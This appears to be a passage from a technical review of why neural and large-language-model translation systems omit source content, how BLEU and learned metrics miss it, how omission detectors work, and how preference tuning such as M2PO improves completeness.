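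Shao and colleagues' experiment with an artificial language gives some support to this account. The language had three words, whose most likely translations had probabilities of 80%, 60% and 40%. In the training data, each word had a 7.5% chance of having no translation and an equal chance of being translated twice, so about half of the training sentences lacked at least one word. A small Transformer trained on a million such pairs then translated 1,000 new sentences. Its output was too short in 53 cases and too long in only 12, although the training data contained as many repetitions as omissions. The least predictable word made up 37% of the words in the sentences that came out too short, compared with 33% on average.

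## Why are omissions harder to notice in neural output, and how can they be found?

Readers who see broken grammar know not to rely on a translation, but when an omission leaves the text fluent, they can find it only by comparing the translation with its source. In the Dutch comparison, 69% of the neural system's omissions could not be detected from the translation alone, compared with 23% of the phrase-based system's.

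In *Machine Translation Believability*, Martindale, Duh and Carpuat (2021) point out that people who don't understand the source respond to how likely the output seems to be right. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) excluded incomprehensible output from *HalOmi*, a set of translations with hand-marked omissions and hallucinations. They reasoned that garbled text does not mislead anyone, whereas most omissions and hallucinations are fluent.

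### Readers and editors

Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, tested how disfluent and misleading translations affect trust. They showed 89 people in the United States five machine translations of news passages, presented as the work of one system. All but the fourth were good translations and were the same for everyone. The fourth was good for 29 people, disfluent for 32, and fluent but misleading for 28. The participants rated their trust in each translation and in the system, then read a human translation of the passage and rated their trust again.

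Participants in Martindale and Carpuat's study reacted strongly to the disfluent translation and much less to the misleading one, although the human translation had shown them the correct meaning. Martindale and Carpuat had expected the misleading translation to do the most damage. In an earlier face-recognition experiment, people lost more trust in an automatic suggestion if they had accepted it before learning it was wrong.

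This was a pilot study with one example of each error. The disfluent passage also had fairly low adequacy, and half of the otherwise successful participants failed its comprehension question, so some of their distrust may have been about its meaning rather than its fluency. The groups also differed at the start: 57% of those who saw the misleading passage began with a positive view of machine translation, compared with 31% of those who saw the disfluent one.

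Neural systems seem to produce more of these misleading sentences. In *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation*, Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues (2019) compared 18 neural and 18 phrase-based systems that translated TED talks from six languages into English. A program counted a translation as fluent if its words were about as predictable, according to a language model, as those of human translations. It counted the translation as inadequate if its scores on two measures of similarity to the reference were both in the range that contains 99% of unrelated sentence pairs.

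Neural systems consistently produced more fluent but inadequate output than statistical systems, especially with little training data or unfamiliar text. The neural system had the higher BLEU score in all 18 pairs matched for language and training data, so low overall quality cannot explain the difference.

However, the automatic labels were rough. In a test against human judgements, 61% of the translations the program labelled fluent were fluent, compared with 57% of all translations. The threshold for labelling a translation inadequate was also so strict that one with a single missing clause would usually pass. The study is therefore better evidence about hallucinations than about ordinary omissions.

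Comparing the output with the source should make omissions easier for editors to find. In a 2014 experiment, students corrected Google's statistical translation of a text. Yamada (2019), in *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, repeated the experiment with neural output for the same text. The amount of editing differed significantly between the two experiments, but the students' cognitive effort did not.

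Yamada also reports that the finished translations were better with neural output. This can happen even if students find a smaller share of the neural errors, because the neural draft may have fewer errors to begin with. Suppose a statistical draft has 40 errors and the students correct 30, while a neural draft has 15 and they correct 7. They miss a quarter of the errors in the statistical draft and more than half in the neural one, but the neural version still ends up with fewer errors (8 against 10).

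Annotators who are looking for errors also miss omissions. In *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary*, Vamvas and Sennrich (2022) ran an automatic detector on translations that three annotators had already checked. It found some omissions that all three had overlooked. In one, the German translation of a headline about Britain's "medical drug supply" had no word for "drug". In another, a Chinese phrase meaning "at present" was missing from the English translation.

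### Why BLEU scores can hide missing content

A system could get a high share of matching word sequences by producing only a few safe words, so BLEU multiplies that share by its brevity penalty:

$$BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c < r \end{cases}$$

Here *c* is the number of words in the output and *r* the number in the reference, both normally added up over the whole test set. Suppose the references for 100 sentences contain 2,000 words, and the output matches them in length except for one missing six-word clause. The penalty is then $e^{1-2000/1994}$, or 0.997, which lowers the score by only 0.3%. If the output has six extra words elsewhere, there is no penalty.

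BLEU can also prefer an incomplete translation to a complete one. With "The doctor did not stop the treatment yesterday" as the reference, these are the scores for two outputs, using sequences of one to four words and ignoring punctuation:

| Output | Matching sequences (geometric mean) | Brevity penalty | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor did not stop the treatment | 100% | 0.867 | 86.7 |
| The physician did not stop the treatment yesterday | 70.7% | 1 | 70.7 |

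The first output lacks "yesterday", but every word sequence in it occurs in the reference. The second is complete but loses almost 30 points because it uses a synonym. In the human evaluation data that Martindale and colleagues used, the correlation between BLEU and adequacy ratings for individual sentences was only 0.46.

### Learned metrics

Developers now often score translation quality with neural networks, some of which compare the output directly with the source and so should be able to detect missing content. In *M2PO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested two of these metrics, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, on the HalOmi translations. They also asked the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash to estimate what percentage of the source content each translation covered.

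| | Average score, no omission | Average score, partial omission | Average score, full omission | Correlation with human omission labels | Correlation without partial omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIWI-XXL | 64.3 | 36.1 | 9.4 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| XCOMET | 79.5 | 52.9 | 16.1 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Coverage estimate | 81.0 | 60.5 | 8.7 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

KIWI-XXL and XCOMET are unreliable for individual sentences. When the coverage estimate was between 30% and 80%, translations with better coverage did not consistently get better scores. But both metrics gave partial omissions much lower scores on average, so Wang and colleagues' conclusion that they have a "systematic blind spot" for partial errors is too strong. Including partial omissions lowered the correlation by 0.12 for KIWI-XXL and 0.11 for XCOMET, but it also lowered the correlation for the coverage estimate by 0.08.

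For example, two systems translated a German instruction to recycle only completely emptied containers. One produced "Please submit emptied containers for recycling", which leaves out both "only" and "completely". The other produced "Please only contribute emptied containers to recycling", which leaves out just "completely". KIWI-XXL gave the first translation 69 points and the second 45, and the largest version of MetricX-24 also rated the first better. XCOMET ranked them correctly, by a small margin. "Contribute emptied containers to recycling" is awkward English, so KIWI-XXL and MetricX-24 may have penalised the wording more than the missing "only".

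### Looking for a translation of each word

A quality score does not show which words are missing, so some researchers have built programs that identify them. *Testing Untestable Neural Machine Translation* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a three-step program for the Chinese messaging app WeChat.

1. The program learns ten likely translations for each source word or phrase from 16 million sentence pairs.
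2. For each word or phrase of a new source sentence, it checks whether any of the ten appears anywhere in the output. If none does, it suspects an omission.
3. It discards the suspicion if the same check often fails on human translations. The limit was 15% of cases for news and 25% for conversation.

The first step scores a source word *s* and a target word *t* by how often they occur in the same sentence pairs:

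$$\text{Rel}(s,t) = \frac{n(s,t)}{\sqrt{n(s)\,n(t)}}$$

Here *n* is the number of pairs that contain the word or words in brackets. If *gestern* occurs in 100 pairs, "yesterday" in 90, and both in 81, the score is about 0.85. If "the" occurs in 60 of the same 100 pairs but in 100,000 pairs altogether, its score is only 0.02.

One Chinese message tells the reader that an aunt has given the reader's red envelope, a gift of money, to the reader's mother. The neural translation began "Third Aunt gave you a red envelope" and left out the mother. The program found none of its ten translations for "mother" and flagged the sentence. But its list included "her" as well as "mom" and "mum", so the program would have missed the same omission in any sentence that used "her" for someone else.

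The third step prevents false alarms for words like "the", which often have no counterpart in Chinese. It also makes the program ignore every omission of a word that translators often leave out, even when the omission changes the meaning.

By 2018, the program was checking about 12 million different translations a day. When it flagged one, WeChat could switch to a backup system, possibly a statistical one. Over six months, the share of English-to-Chinese translations that it flagged for omission or repetition fell from 18.6% to 4.1%. The developers used the flagged sentences to improve the system, so the decrease may be smaller for omissions that the program cannot detect.

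### Deleting part of the source

The detector that Vamvas and Sennrich designed needs no list of translations. It uses an existing translation model to test whether the output would fit a shorter source sentence better, a method they call contrastive conditioning. Suppose a system has translated *Der Arzt hat die Behandlung gestern nicht abgebrochen* as "The doctor did not stop the treatment". The detector deletes one phrase at a time from the German and calculates the average log-probability per token of the unchanged English. With invented numbers, the result might be:

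| Source sentence | Average log-probability of the translation |
|---|---|
| Complete | −0.50 |
| Without *gestern* | −0.35 |
| Without *die Behandlung* | −1.40 |

Deleting *gestern* from the source makes the model assign less probability to "yesterday". The translation, which lacks that word, therefore becomes more probable, and the detector marks *gestern* as omitted. Deleting *die Behandlung* makes "the treatment" much less probable, which suggests that the translation does cover it.

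The detector uses a grammar parser to choose which phrases to delete. Each phrase must form a complete grammatical unit and contain a noun, main verb, adjective, number, adverb or interjection. The parser's grammatical scheme classes the English "not" as a particle, so the detector would not test whether "not" alone is missing.

Vamvas and Sennrich tested the method on news translations from the 2020 WMT evaluation. The table compares their results with those of Zheng and colleagues. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that contain an omission, and recall is the share of sentences with omissions that the detector flags. The second column gives the precision that random flagging would achieve.

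| Test | Sentences with an omission | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, English–Chinese news | 27% | 51% | 69% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Chinese–English news | 16% | 43% | 65% |
| Zheng and colleagues, English–Chinese conversation | 14% | 52% | 40% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Chinese–English conversation | 12% | 30% | 49% |
| Vamvas and Sennrich, English–German news | 10% | 22% | 19% |
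| Vamvas and Sennrich, Chinese–English news | 18% | 26% | 62% |

Both detectors did better than chance, but about half or more of the sentences they flagged had no marked omission. The WeChat program scored higher, but its developers labelled the test sentences themselves and used limits for the third step that worked well on those same sentences. They also tested a simple dictionary check, which found at least 97% of the omissions only because it flagged almost every sentence.

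The precision figures for contrastive conditioning depend on incomplete annotations, so Vamvas and Sennrich asked two language experts per language pair to judge the passages the detector had marked. For English–German, 36% were real omissions, but only 14% were for Chinese–English.

In many of the false alarms, the translation had legitimately condensed the source. For "in the next few days", the German translation had *in den nächsten Tagen*, literally "in the next days". The detector marked "few" as missing, although the German is normal and complete. In the Chinese for "including in the Arctic", it marked a word meaning "among" that English does not need.

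Vamvas and Sennrich trained a network to detect omissions using artificial English–German examples, which they made by deleting phrases from source sentences and translating what was left. The network had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.95 on other artificial omissions, but only 0.11 on real ones.

### Signals from inside the translation system

Dale and colleagues built HalOmi from natural errors for this reason. They translated text in 18 directions with a small version of NLLB-200 and kept 144 to 197 sentences per direction, favouring those that looked suspicious according to existing metrics. Professional translators marked the omitted words and graded each omission by length. One or two missing words counted as a word-level omission, the mildest category, even if one of them was "not". Three or more counted as a partial omission, and nearly the whole sentence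 as a full one.

Dale and colleagues compared detectors by how often each one ranked the worse of two translations as worse. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They tested omission detection only on translations without hallucinations.

| Method | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the system gave its own output | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Contribution of each source word | 0.58 | 0.77 |
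| Unusual attention weights | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Similarity of sentence meanings (LaBSE) | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Learned quality metric (COMET-QE) | 0.75 | 0.59 |

The probability the system assigned to its translation was one of the best signs of a hallucination but nearly useless for detecting omissions. It was about as high when the system left something out as when it translated everything. This fits the evidence that neural models can give an incomplete translation a higher probability than a complete one.

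Wang and colleagues found that the model's probability rose steadily with coverage on the same data. The two results probably differ because Wang's team used a different translation model and included hallucinations. Most full hallucinations in HalOmi are also full omissions, so a signal that detects only hallucinations would still appear to follow coverage.

The best method for detecting omissions estimates how much each source word contributed to the output. It easily caught a Spanish translation that kept a sentence about the discovery of a pharaoh's tomb in 1922 but dropped the next sentence, about the tomb being almost undisturbed. It did not catch a translation that left out "in a way" from "made in a way to please the general public". Dale and colleagues count this as a missed omission, though a human translator might also drop the phrase for style.

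When Dale and colleagues artificially caused more errors by weakening the system's connection to the source, the word-contribution method's score fell from 0.77 to 0.62, and another method came first.

### Comparing whole documents

A translator may move a detail into the next sentence, where a detector that checks one sentence at a time will not find it. Checking the whole document avoids this problem but can miss real omissions. If a translation leaves out "the doctor" in one paragraph but mentions the doctor in ten others, a simple search will still find a match.

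In *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints*, Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2026) limit the search to corresponding parts of the two documents. A multilingual network first represents every token as a vector, giving similar vectors to tokens with similar meanings. The method then works from large sections down to single tokens.

1. It divides both documents in half and compares the average similarity of the halves.
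2. It keeps the pairs of sections that match best, along with some neighbouring ones, and rules out the rest.
3. It halves the sections and repeats the comparison until it reaches single tokens.
4. It gives each source token *i* an omission score of $1 - \max_j S_{ij}$, where $S_{ij}$ is its similarity to target token *j* in the remaining sections.

A source token with no close match gets a high score. On documents from the 2024 WMT evaluation, omitted tokens scored higher than other tokens in 86.7% of comparisons for English–German, up from 83.1% without the restricted search. For Japanese–Chinese, the restricted search raised the figure from 73.3% to 78.8%. Both results are close to those for short segments (86.9% and 80.1%).

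Wastl and colleagues also asked the language model GPT-5.4-mini to align the words directly, giving it one example in the prompt. It was competitive on single sentences in some languages, but on whole documents almost all its links were wrong. They did not test larger models or train this one for the task.

The score can still miss an omitted word if a similar word occurs nearby, and it can flag a word that the translator has legitimately condensed. Omitted tokens are also rare, so even a good ranking can produce many false alarms. Suppose a source document has 10,000 tokens, 1% of them are missing from the translation, and a detector finds 70% of the missing tokens while wrongly flagging 15% of the others. These detection rates are realistic for a ranking as good as the English–German one. The detector would find 70 omitted tokens and raise 1,485 false alarms, or about 21 for each omitted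 token it found.

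## Do Transformers and large language models still leave content out?

Transformers and large language models still omit content, but in recent error counts, mistranslations are far more common than omissions. Two Transformers from 2019 left out less than a recurrent system from 2017, and several recent language models left out very little even from difficult ancient texts. But when four of these models translated the same passages, one left out far more than the other three.

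### From recurrent networks to Transformers

*Fine-grained Human Evaluation of Transformer and Recurrent Approaches to Neural Machine Translation* (Ye and Toral, 2020) compared three systems that translate English news into Chinese. The recurrent system, from the University of Edinburgh, had the highest BLEU score for this direction at WMT 2017. The two Transformers were entries from 2019, one from a team called PATECH and one from the company Kingsoft. Two native speakers of Chinese marked the errors in 100 sentences, though only one annotated the Kingsoft output. The table gives the percentage of characters marked with each type of error.

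| | Recurrent, 2017 | PATECH Transformer, 2019 | Kingsoft Transformer, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 7.49 | 4.50 | 4.39 |
| Untranslated | 3.16 | 3.27 | 2.45 |
| Word order | 2.32 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| Omission | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Addition | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| All errors | 17.93 | 11.85 | 10.40 |

Omission fell by 46% and mistranslation by 40% between the recurrent system and the PATECH Transformer. Omission's share of all errors hardly changed, going from 3.4% to 2.8%. This looks like a general improvement in quality rather than one specific to missing content. The systems are also two years apart, so better data and training methods may explain part of the change.

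The drop in omissions is less certain than the drop in mistranslations. Ye and Toral report both as significant at the 0.1% level, but there were few omissions. Six characters make up 0.16% of the Kingsoft output, so the 100 sentences contain about 3,750 characters. The omission rates therefore correspond to about 46 marked characters for the recurrent system and 25 for the PATECH Transformer, counting both annotators' marks. A chi-squared test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.01. Halving them, because both annotators marked the same text, raises the p-value to about 0.08. The drop in mistranslations remains highly significant either way.

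These percentages may also understate omission. An annotator can mark every character of a mistranslated phrase, but a missing phrase has no characters in the output, so the figures don't show how much was missing. The omission labels were fairly reliable, with an average kappa of 0.60 for agreement between annotators, compared with 0.37 in the Croatian study.

### Professional annotations from 2024

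Professional translators used MQM labels to mark errors in the systems' output for the 2024 WMT campaign. Wastl and colleagues calculated how much of the text these labels covered in about 3,000 translated documents each for English–German and Japanese–Chinese. Omissions made up 0.2% of the characters in one language pair and 1.1% in the other.

If words are missing at the same rate as characters, 0.2% is about one missing word in every 25 sentences of 20 words, and 1.1% is about one in every four or five. Google's 2017 system falls between the two, with about one missing word in every seven sentences of the Dutch comparison. The 2024 figures therefore don't show that omissions have become rarer everywhere since 2017. They also combine strong and weak systems and cover different language pairs.

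Wang and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash's coverage estimate, which they had tested on HalOmi, to compare systems on the 2023 WMT test set, in both directions between English and each of Chinese, German and Japanese. Estimated coverage averaged 97.9% for GPT-4o, 97.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash itself, and between 95.1% and 97.1% for six open models with 4 to 35 billion parameters. Every system had its lowest coverage when translating from Japanese into English.

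These coverage figures are more useful for comparing systems than for measuring how much content any of them leaves out. On the HalOmi translations, the same kind of estimate averaged only 81.0% even where human annotators had found no omission, so a coverage of 97.9% does not mean that 2.1% of the content was missing.

### A Chinese novel in Japanese

In *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation*, Wang and Di (2026) had eight language models from 2024 and 2025 translate 500 short segments of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, an eighteenth-century Chinese novel, into Japanese. Each segment contains something specific to Chinese culture, such as an idiom, a religious belief or a garment.

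Mistranslation was the most frequent error in all eight models. The three models with the best overall ratings mistranslated 25% to 36% of the segments, and DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated 52.7%. Omission stayed below 5.4% in every model. Even the lowest mistranslation rate was more than four times the highest omission rate.

The true omission rate may be somewhat higher. DeepSeek-R1 had no obvious error in 33.8% of its translations, which leaves 13.5% for the other three error types. This suggests that each translation received only one label. If so, a segment with both a mistranslation and an omission may count only as mistranslated. The segments were also short, averaging 15 to 32 tokens depending on the category, and earlier neural systems lost the most content in long sentences.

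Wang and Di use "undertranslation" for source text that a model copies into the output, which MQM calls "untranslated". This is a third meaning of the word, besides omission and wording that is too vague. Each model copied source text in fewer than 7% of its translations. They use "overtranslation" for any information that is not in the source, which other schemes call addition.

Additions were more common than omissions in at least three of the models. They occurred in 9.5% of the translations by the version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering, and in 8.1% of those by Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the older comparisons, additions were usually much rarer than omissions. Wang and Di blame the additions on the long reasoning of some models, which can lead those models to explain too much. The evidence for this is mixed, since their main comparison lists Gemini 2.5 Flash as a model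 that does not reason.

Some losses in the novel are hard to classify. One character says that someone has become a "fragrant bun" again, meaning a person everybody wants. The Japanese translator Ito Sohei kept the bun and explained the meaning in brackets. All eight models wrote that the person was popular or in great demand. Their translations keep the meaning but drop the image, so one annotator could accept them while another marks an omission.

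### Buddhist scriptures in English

Omission ranked much higher in a study of another old text. *From Outliers to Errors* (Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso, 2026) examined translations of 1,700 passages from Pali, the ancient Indian language of the Theravada Buddhist scriptures. Four commercial models produced them in May 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.3.

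Three established English translations exist for each passage. The researchers used a neural network to turn every translation into a vector that represents its meaning. They then measured how far each machine translation $c$ was from the average $\bar r$ of the three human ones, $r_1$ to $r_3$:

$$\text{drift} = \frac{\lVert c - \bar r \rVert}{\frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} \lVert r_k - \bar r \rVert}$$

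A drift of 1 means the machine translation is as far from the average as a typical human one. Of the 6,800 machine translations, 1,203 had a drift above 1.5. Three other language models judged these by majority vote, without knowing which system had produced them. An error counted as major if it would materially mislead someone who read only the translation.

The judges found 169 major errors. Omission or truncation was the most common type, with 52 cases, but Grok 4.3 was responsible for 48 of them:

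| Type of major error | Grok 4.3 | Other three models combined |
|---|---|---|
| Omission or truncation | 48 | 4 |
| Wrong doctrinal term | 19 | 16 |
| Wrong person or role | 10 | 12 |
| Addition or hallucination | 13 | 7 |
| Negation | 13 | 5 |
| Repetition left abbreviated, as in the source | 10 | 1 |
| Other | 3 | 8 |
| All | 116 | 53 |

Without Grok 4.3, omission would be only the fifth most common type of error. Grok 4.3 had a major omission in 2.8% of its translations, and the other three models in fewer than 0.1% of theirs. Because all four translated the same passages with the same instructions, the difficulty of Pali cannot explain the difference. In 132 of the 150 passages where the judges found a major error of any type, only one model had made one.

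The way the researchers selected translations probably made omission look more important than it was. A translation that stops halfway is far from all three human versions, whereas one wrong term changes the overall meaning vector much less. The selection probably missed small omissions for the same reason. One of the researchers, who has formal training in Pali, checked 200 translations with a drift below 1.5 and found 3 major errors. At that rate, the roughly 5,600 translations below the threshold would contain about 84 more, but the sample is small and the number could be anywhere from about 30 to 240. Metzger and colleagues do not break these errors down by type, so the full ranking could be different.

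The judges were also imperfect. The researcher and the panel both judged a sample of 300 translations, made up of these 200 and 100 others with a drift above 1.5. The researcher found 15 major errors in the sample. The panel identified 10 of these and labelled 5 other translations as major errors. Negation errors have their own category, so a missing "not" may not count as an omission. These problems are unlikely to explain a difference as large as 48 to 4.

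Average length would not have revealed the omissions, because a model can translate concisely without losing content, or leave out passages and be wordy elsewhere. Grok 4.3's translations were on average about 6% longer than the human ones, despite all its omissions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's were about 6% shorter, yet it had at most four major omissions.

### Longer texts

Metzger and colleagues' test also gives some evidence about longer output. They sent several passages in each request, up to about 3,000 tokens of Pali, and asked for all the translations in one reply. The average passage has about 200 tokens, so a typical request contained about 15. A model that shortens its replies when it has a lot to translate could omit the ends of passages. The researchers did not repeat the test with one passage per request, so it is unclear whether grouping the passages caused Grok 4.3's omissions. The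 other three models translated the same amount of text with almost no major omissions, at least among the translations that the judges saw.

Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, used continuous passages of about 215 words by Galen, a Greek physician of the second century. Specialists in ancient medicine evaluated 60 English translations by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their MQM scheme has separate labels for omission and undertranslation, and the score for each passage is

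$$100 - 100 \times \frac{n_{\text{minor}} + 5\,n_{\text{major}} + 25\,n_{\text{critical}}}{\text{number of words}}$$

where each *n* is the number of errors of that severity. Ten passages came from a theoretical work on the mixture of bodily qualities, for which the average score was 95.2. For a passage of 215 words, this corresponds to about 10 penalty points, or two major errors. The score combines all types of error, so it sets an upper limit on omission. On average, these translations could have had at most two major omissions per passage, and only if they had no other errors.

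The other ten passages came from a book of drug recipes that nobody had translated into English before, and their average score was only 79.9. Two passages full of rare terms caused most of the difference. The models failed badly on both, but their scores for the other eight were within 4 points of those for the theoretical work. Rarer terms predicted lower scores almost perfectly (a correlation of −0.97). Earlier systems also struggled with very rare words and tended to drop them. The overall scores do not show whether the newer models dropped ingredient names or mistranslated them.

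Passages of this length are still much shorter than a chapter or a report. A model that translates a whole document at once can skip an entire paragraph, and a test with short passages can't reveal this error.

### Training models to be complete

Ordinary training never directly compares a complete translation with an incomplete one, which is one reason for the length bias of neural systems. Preference tuning makes this comparison. Developers show the model a better translation $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$ of the same source text $x$, and adjust it to make the better one more probable. The version that Wang and colleagues used minimises

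$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{P(y_w \mid x)}{P(y_l \mid x)}\right) - \log P(y_w \mid x)$$

As before, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The first term shrinks as the better translation becomes more probable relative to the worse one. The second term keeps the better translation probable in absolute terms, so the model does not just learn to avoid the worse one.

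Suppose the translation with "yesterday" has a log-probability of −3.7 and the one without it −2.7, as in the earlier example about length normalisation. The first term is then about 0.74. If training changes these log-probabilities to −2.7 and −4.7, the first term falls to about 0.60, and the complete translation becomes the more probable one.

The result depends on how developers decide which translation is better. A 2024 method called word alignment as preference uses links between source and target words to make this choice. Good but free translations also leave some words unlinked, so a model that learns to avoid unlinked words may become too literal. Wang and colleagues report that such methods often make translations more faithful but lower their general quality.

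Their own method, M²PO, replaces the word links with a language model's judgement. It has four main steps.

1. GPT-4o-mini and the model in training each produce four translations of a source text.
2. A quality metric gives each translation a score from 0 to 100. GPT-4o-mini then judges how well the translation matches the source, and the method multiplies the score by 1 for a full match, 0.7 or 0.3 for a partial match, or 0.1 for no match.
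3. The method combines this result with the probability that the model in training gives the translation, and ranks all eight.
4. It pairs the best translation with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on. The model learns from all four pairs, and those with a larger difference count more.

The second step can correct mistakes like the one the metric KIWI-XXL made with the recycling instruction, scoring the less complete translation 69 and the more complete one 45. If GPT-4o-mini rated the two translations 0.3 and 0.7, their scores would become 20.7 and 31.5, and the more complete translation would rank higher.

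The fourth step matters because a translation with a partial omission is rarely the worst of eight candidates. A method that compares only the best translation with the worst would mostly teach the model to avoid severe failures.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to GemmaX2-28-9B, an open translation model with 9 billion parameters, using about 20,000 source texts. Training took about two hours on one graphics processor. The table gives averages for the six translation directions of the 2023 WMT test set. Gemini again estimated coverage, and XCOMET is an automatic measure of general quality.

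| | Coverage | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| GemmaX2-28-9B before tuning | 96.09 | 87.16 |
| Trained only on the best candidates | 96.81 | 87.79 |
| Standard preference tuning | 97.13 | 88.59 |
| M²PO without the check for a match | 96.99 | 89.28 |
| Full M²PO | 97.87 | 89.67 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 97.89 | 89.16 |

Coverage and general quality both rose. Without the check in the second step, M²PO's coverage was slightly lower than standard tuning's, so the check accounts for the improvement in coverage over standard tuning. Most of the improvement in XCOMET came from the other changes.

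The share of translations with an estimated coverage between 30% and 80% fell to 3.0%, compared with 6.1% after standard preference tuning. Wang and colleagues treat coverage in this range as a sign of partial errors, which include partial hallucinations as well as omissions. The share of omissions alone may therefore have changed by more or less than half.

It is surprising that the third step uses the model's own probability, because Dale and colleagues had found a system's probability almost useless for detecting omissions. The weight given to it rises from 0.1 to 0.9 during training. Yet coverage fell to 97.06 when Wang's team left it out. One possible explanation is that the probability mainly helps the model avoid hallucinations, which it detects much better than omissions.

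Both the training signal and the coverage score come from language models that judge faithfulness, so the tuned model could have learned to score well with such models without translating more faithfully. A human evaluation makes this less likely. Experts compared translations of 450 English texts into Chinese, German and Japanese, chosen to include many difficult cases. They rated 72.7% of the original GemmaX2's translations as full matches, compared with 89.1% of the tuned model's. General quality rose from 3.53 to 4.37 on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o-mini, which had supplied half the training candidates, reached 87.1% and 4.33. The tuned model had only nine more full matches out of 450 than GPT-4o-mini, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

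The method also works without a commercial model. In another test, GemmaX2 produced all the candidates and the open model Gemma 3 judged the matches. Coverage rose from 96.09 to 97.37, and XCOMET from 87.16 to 89.16.
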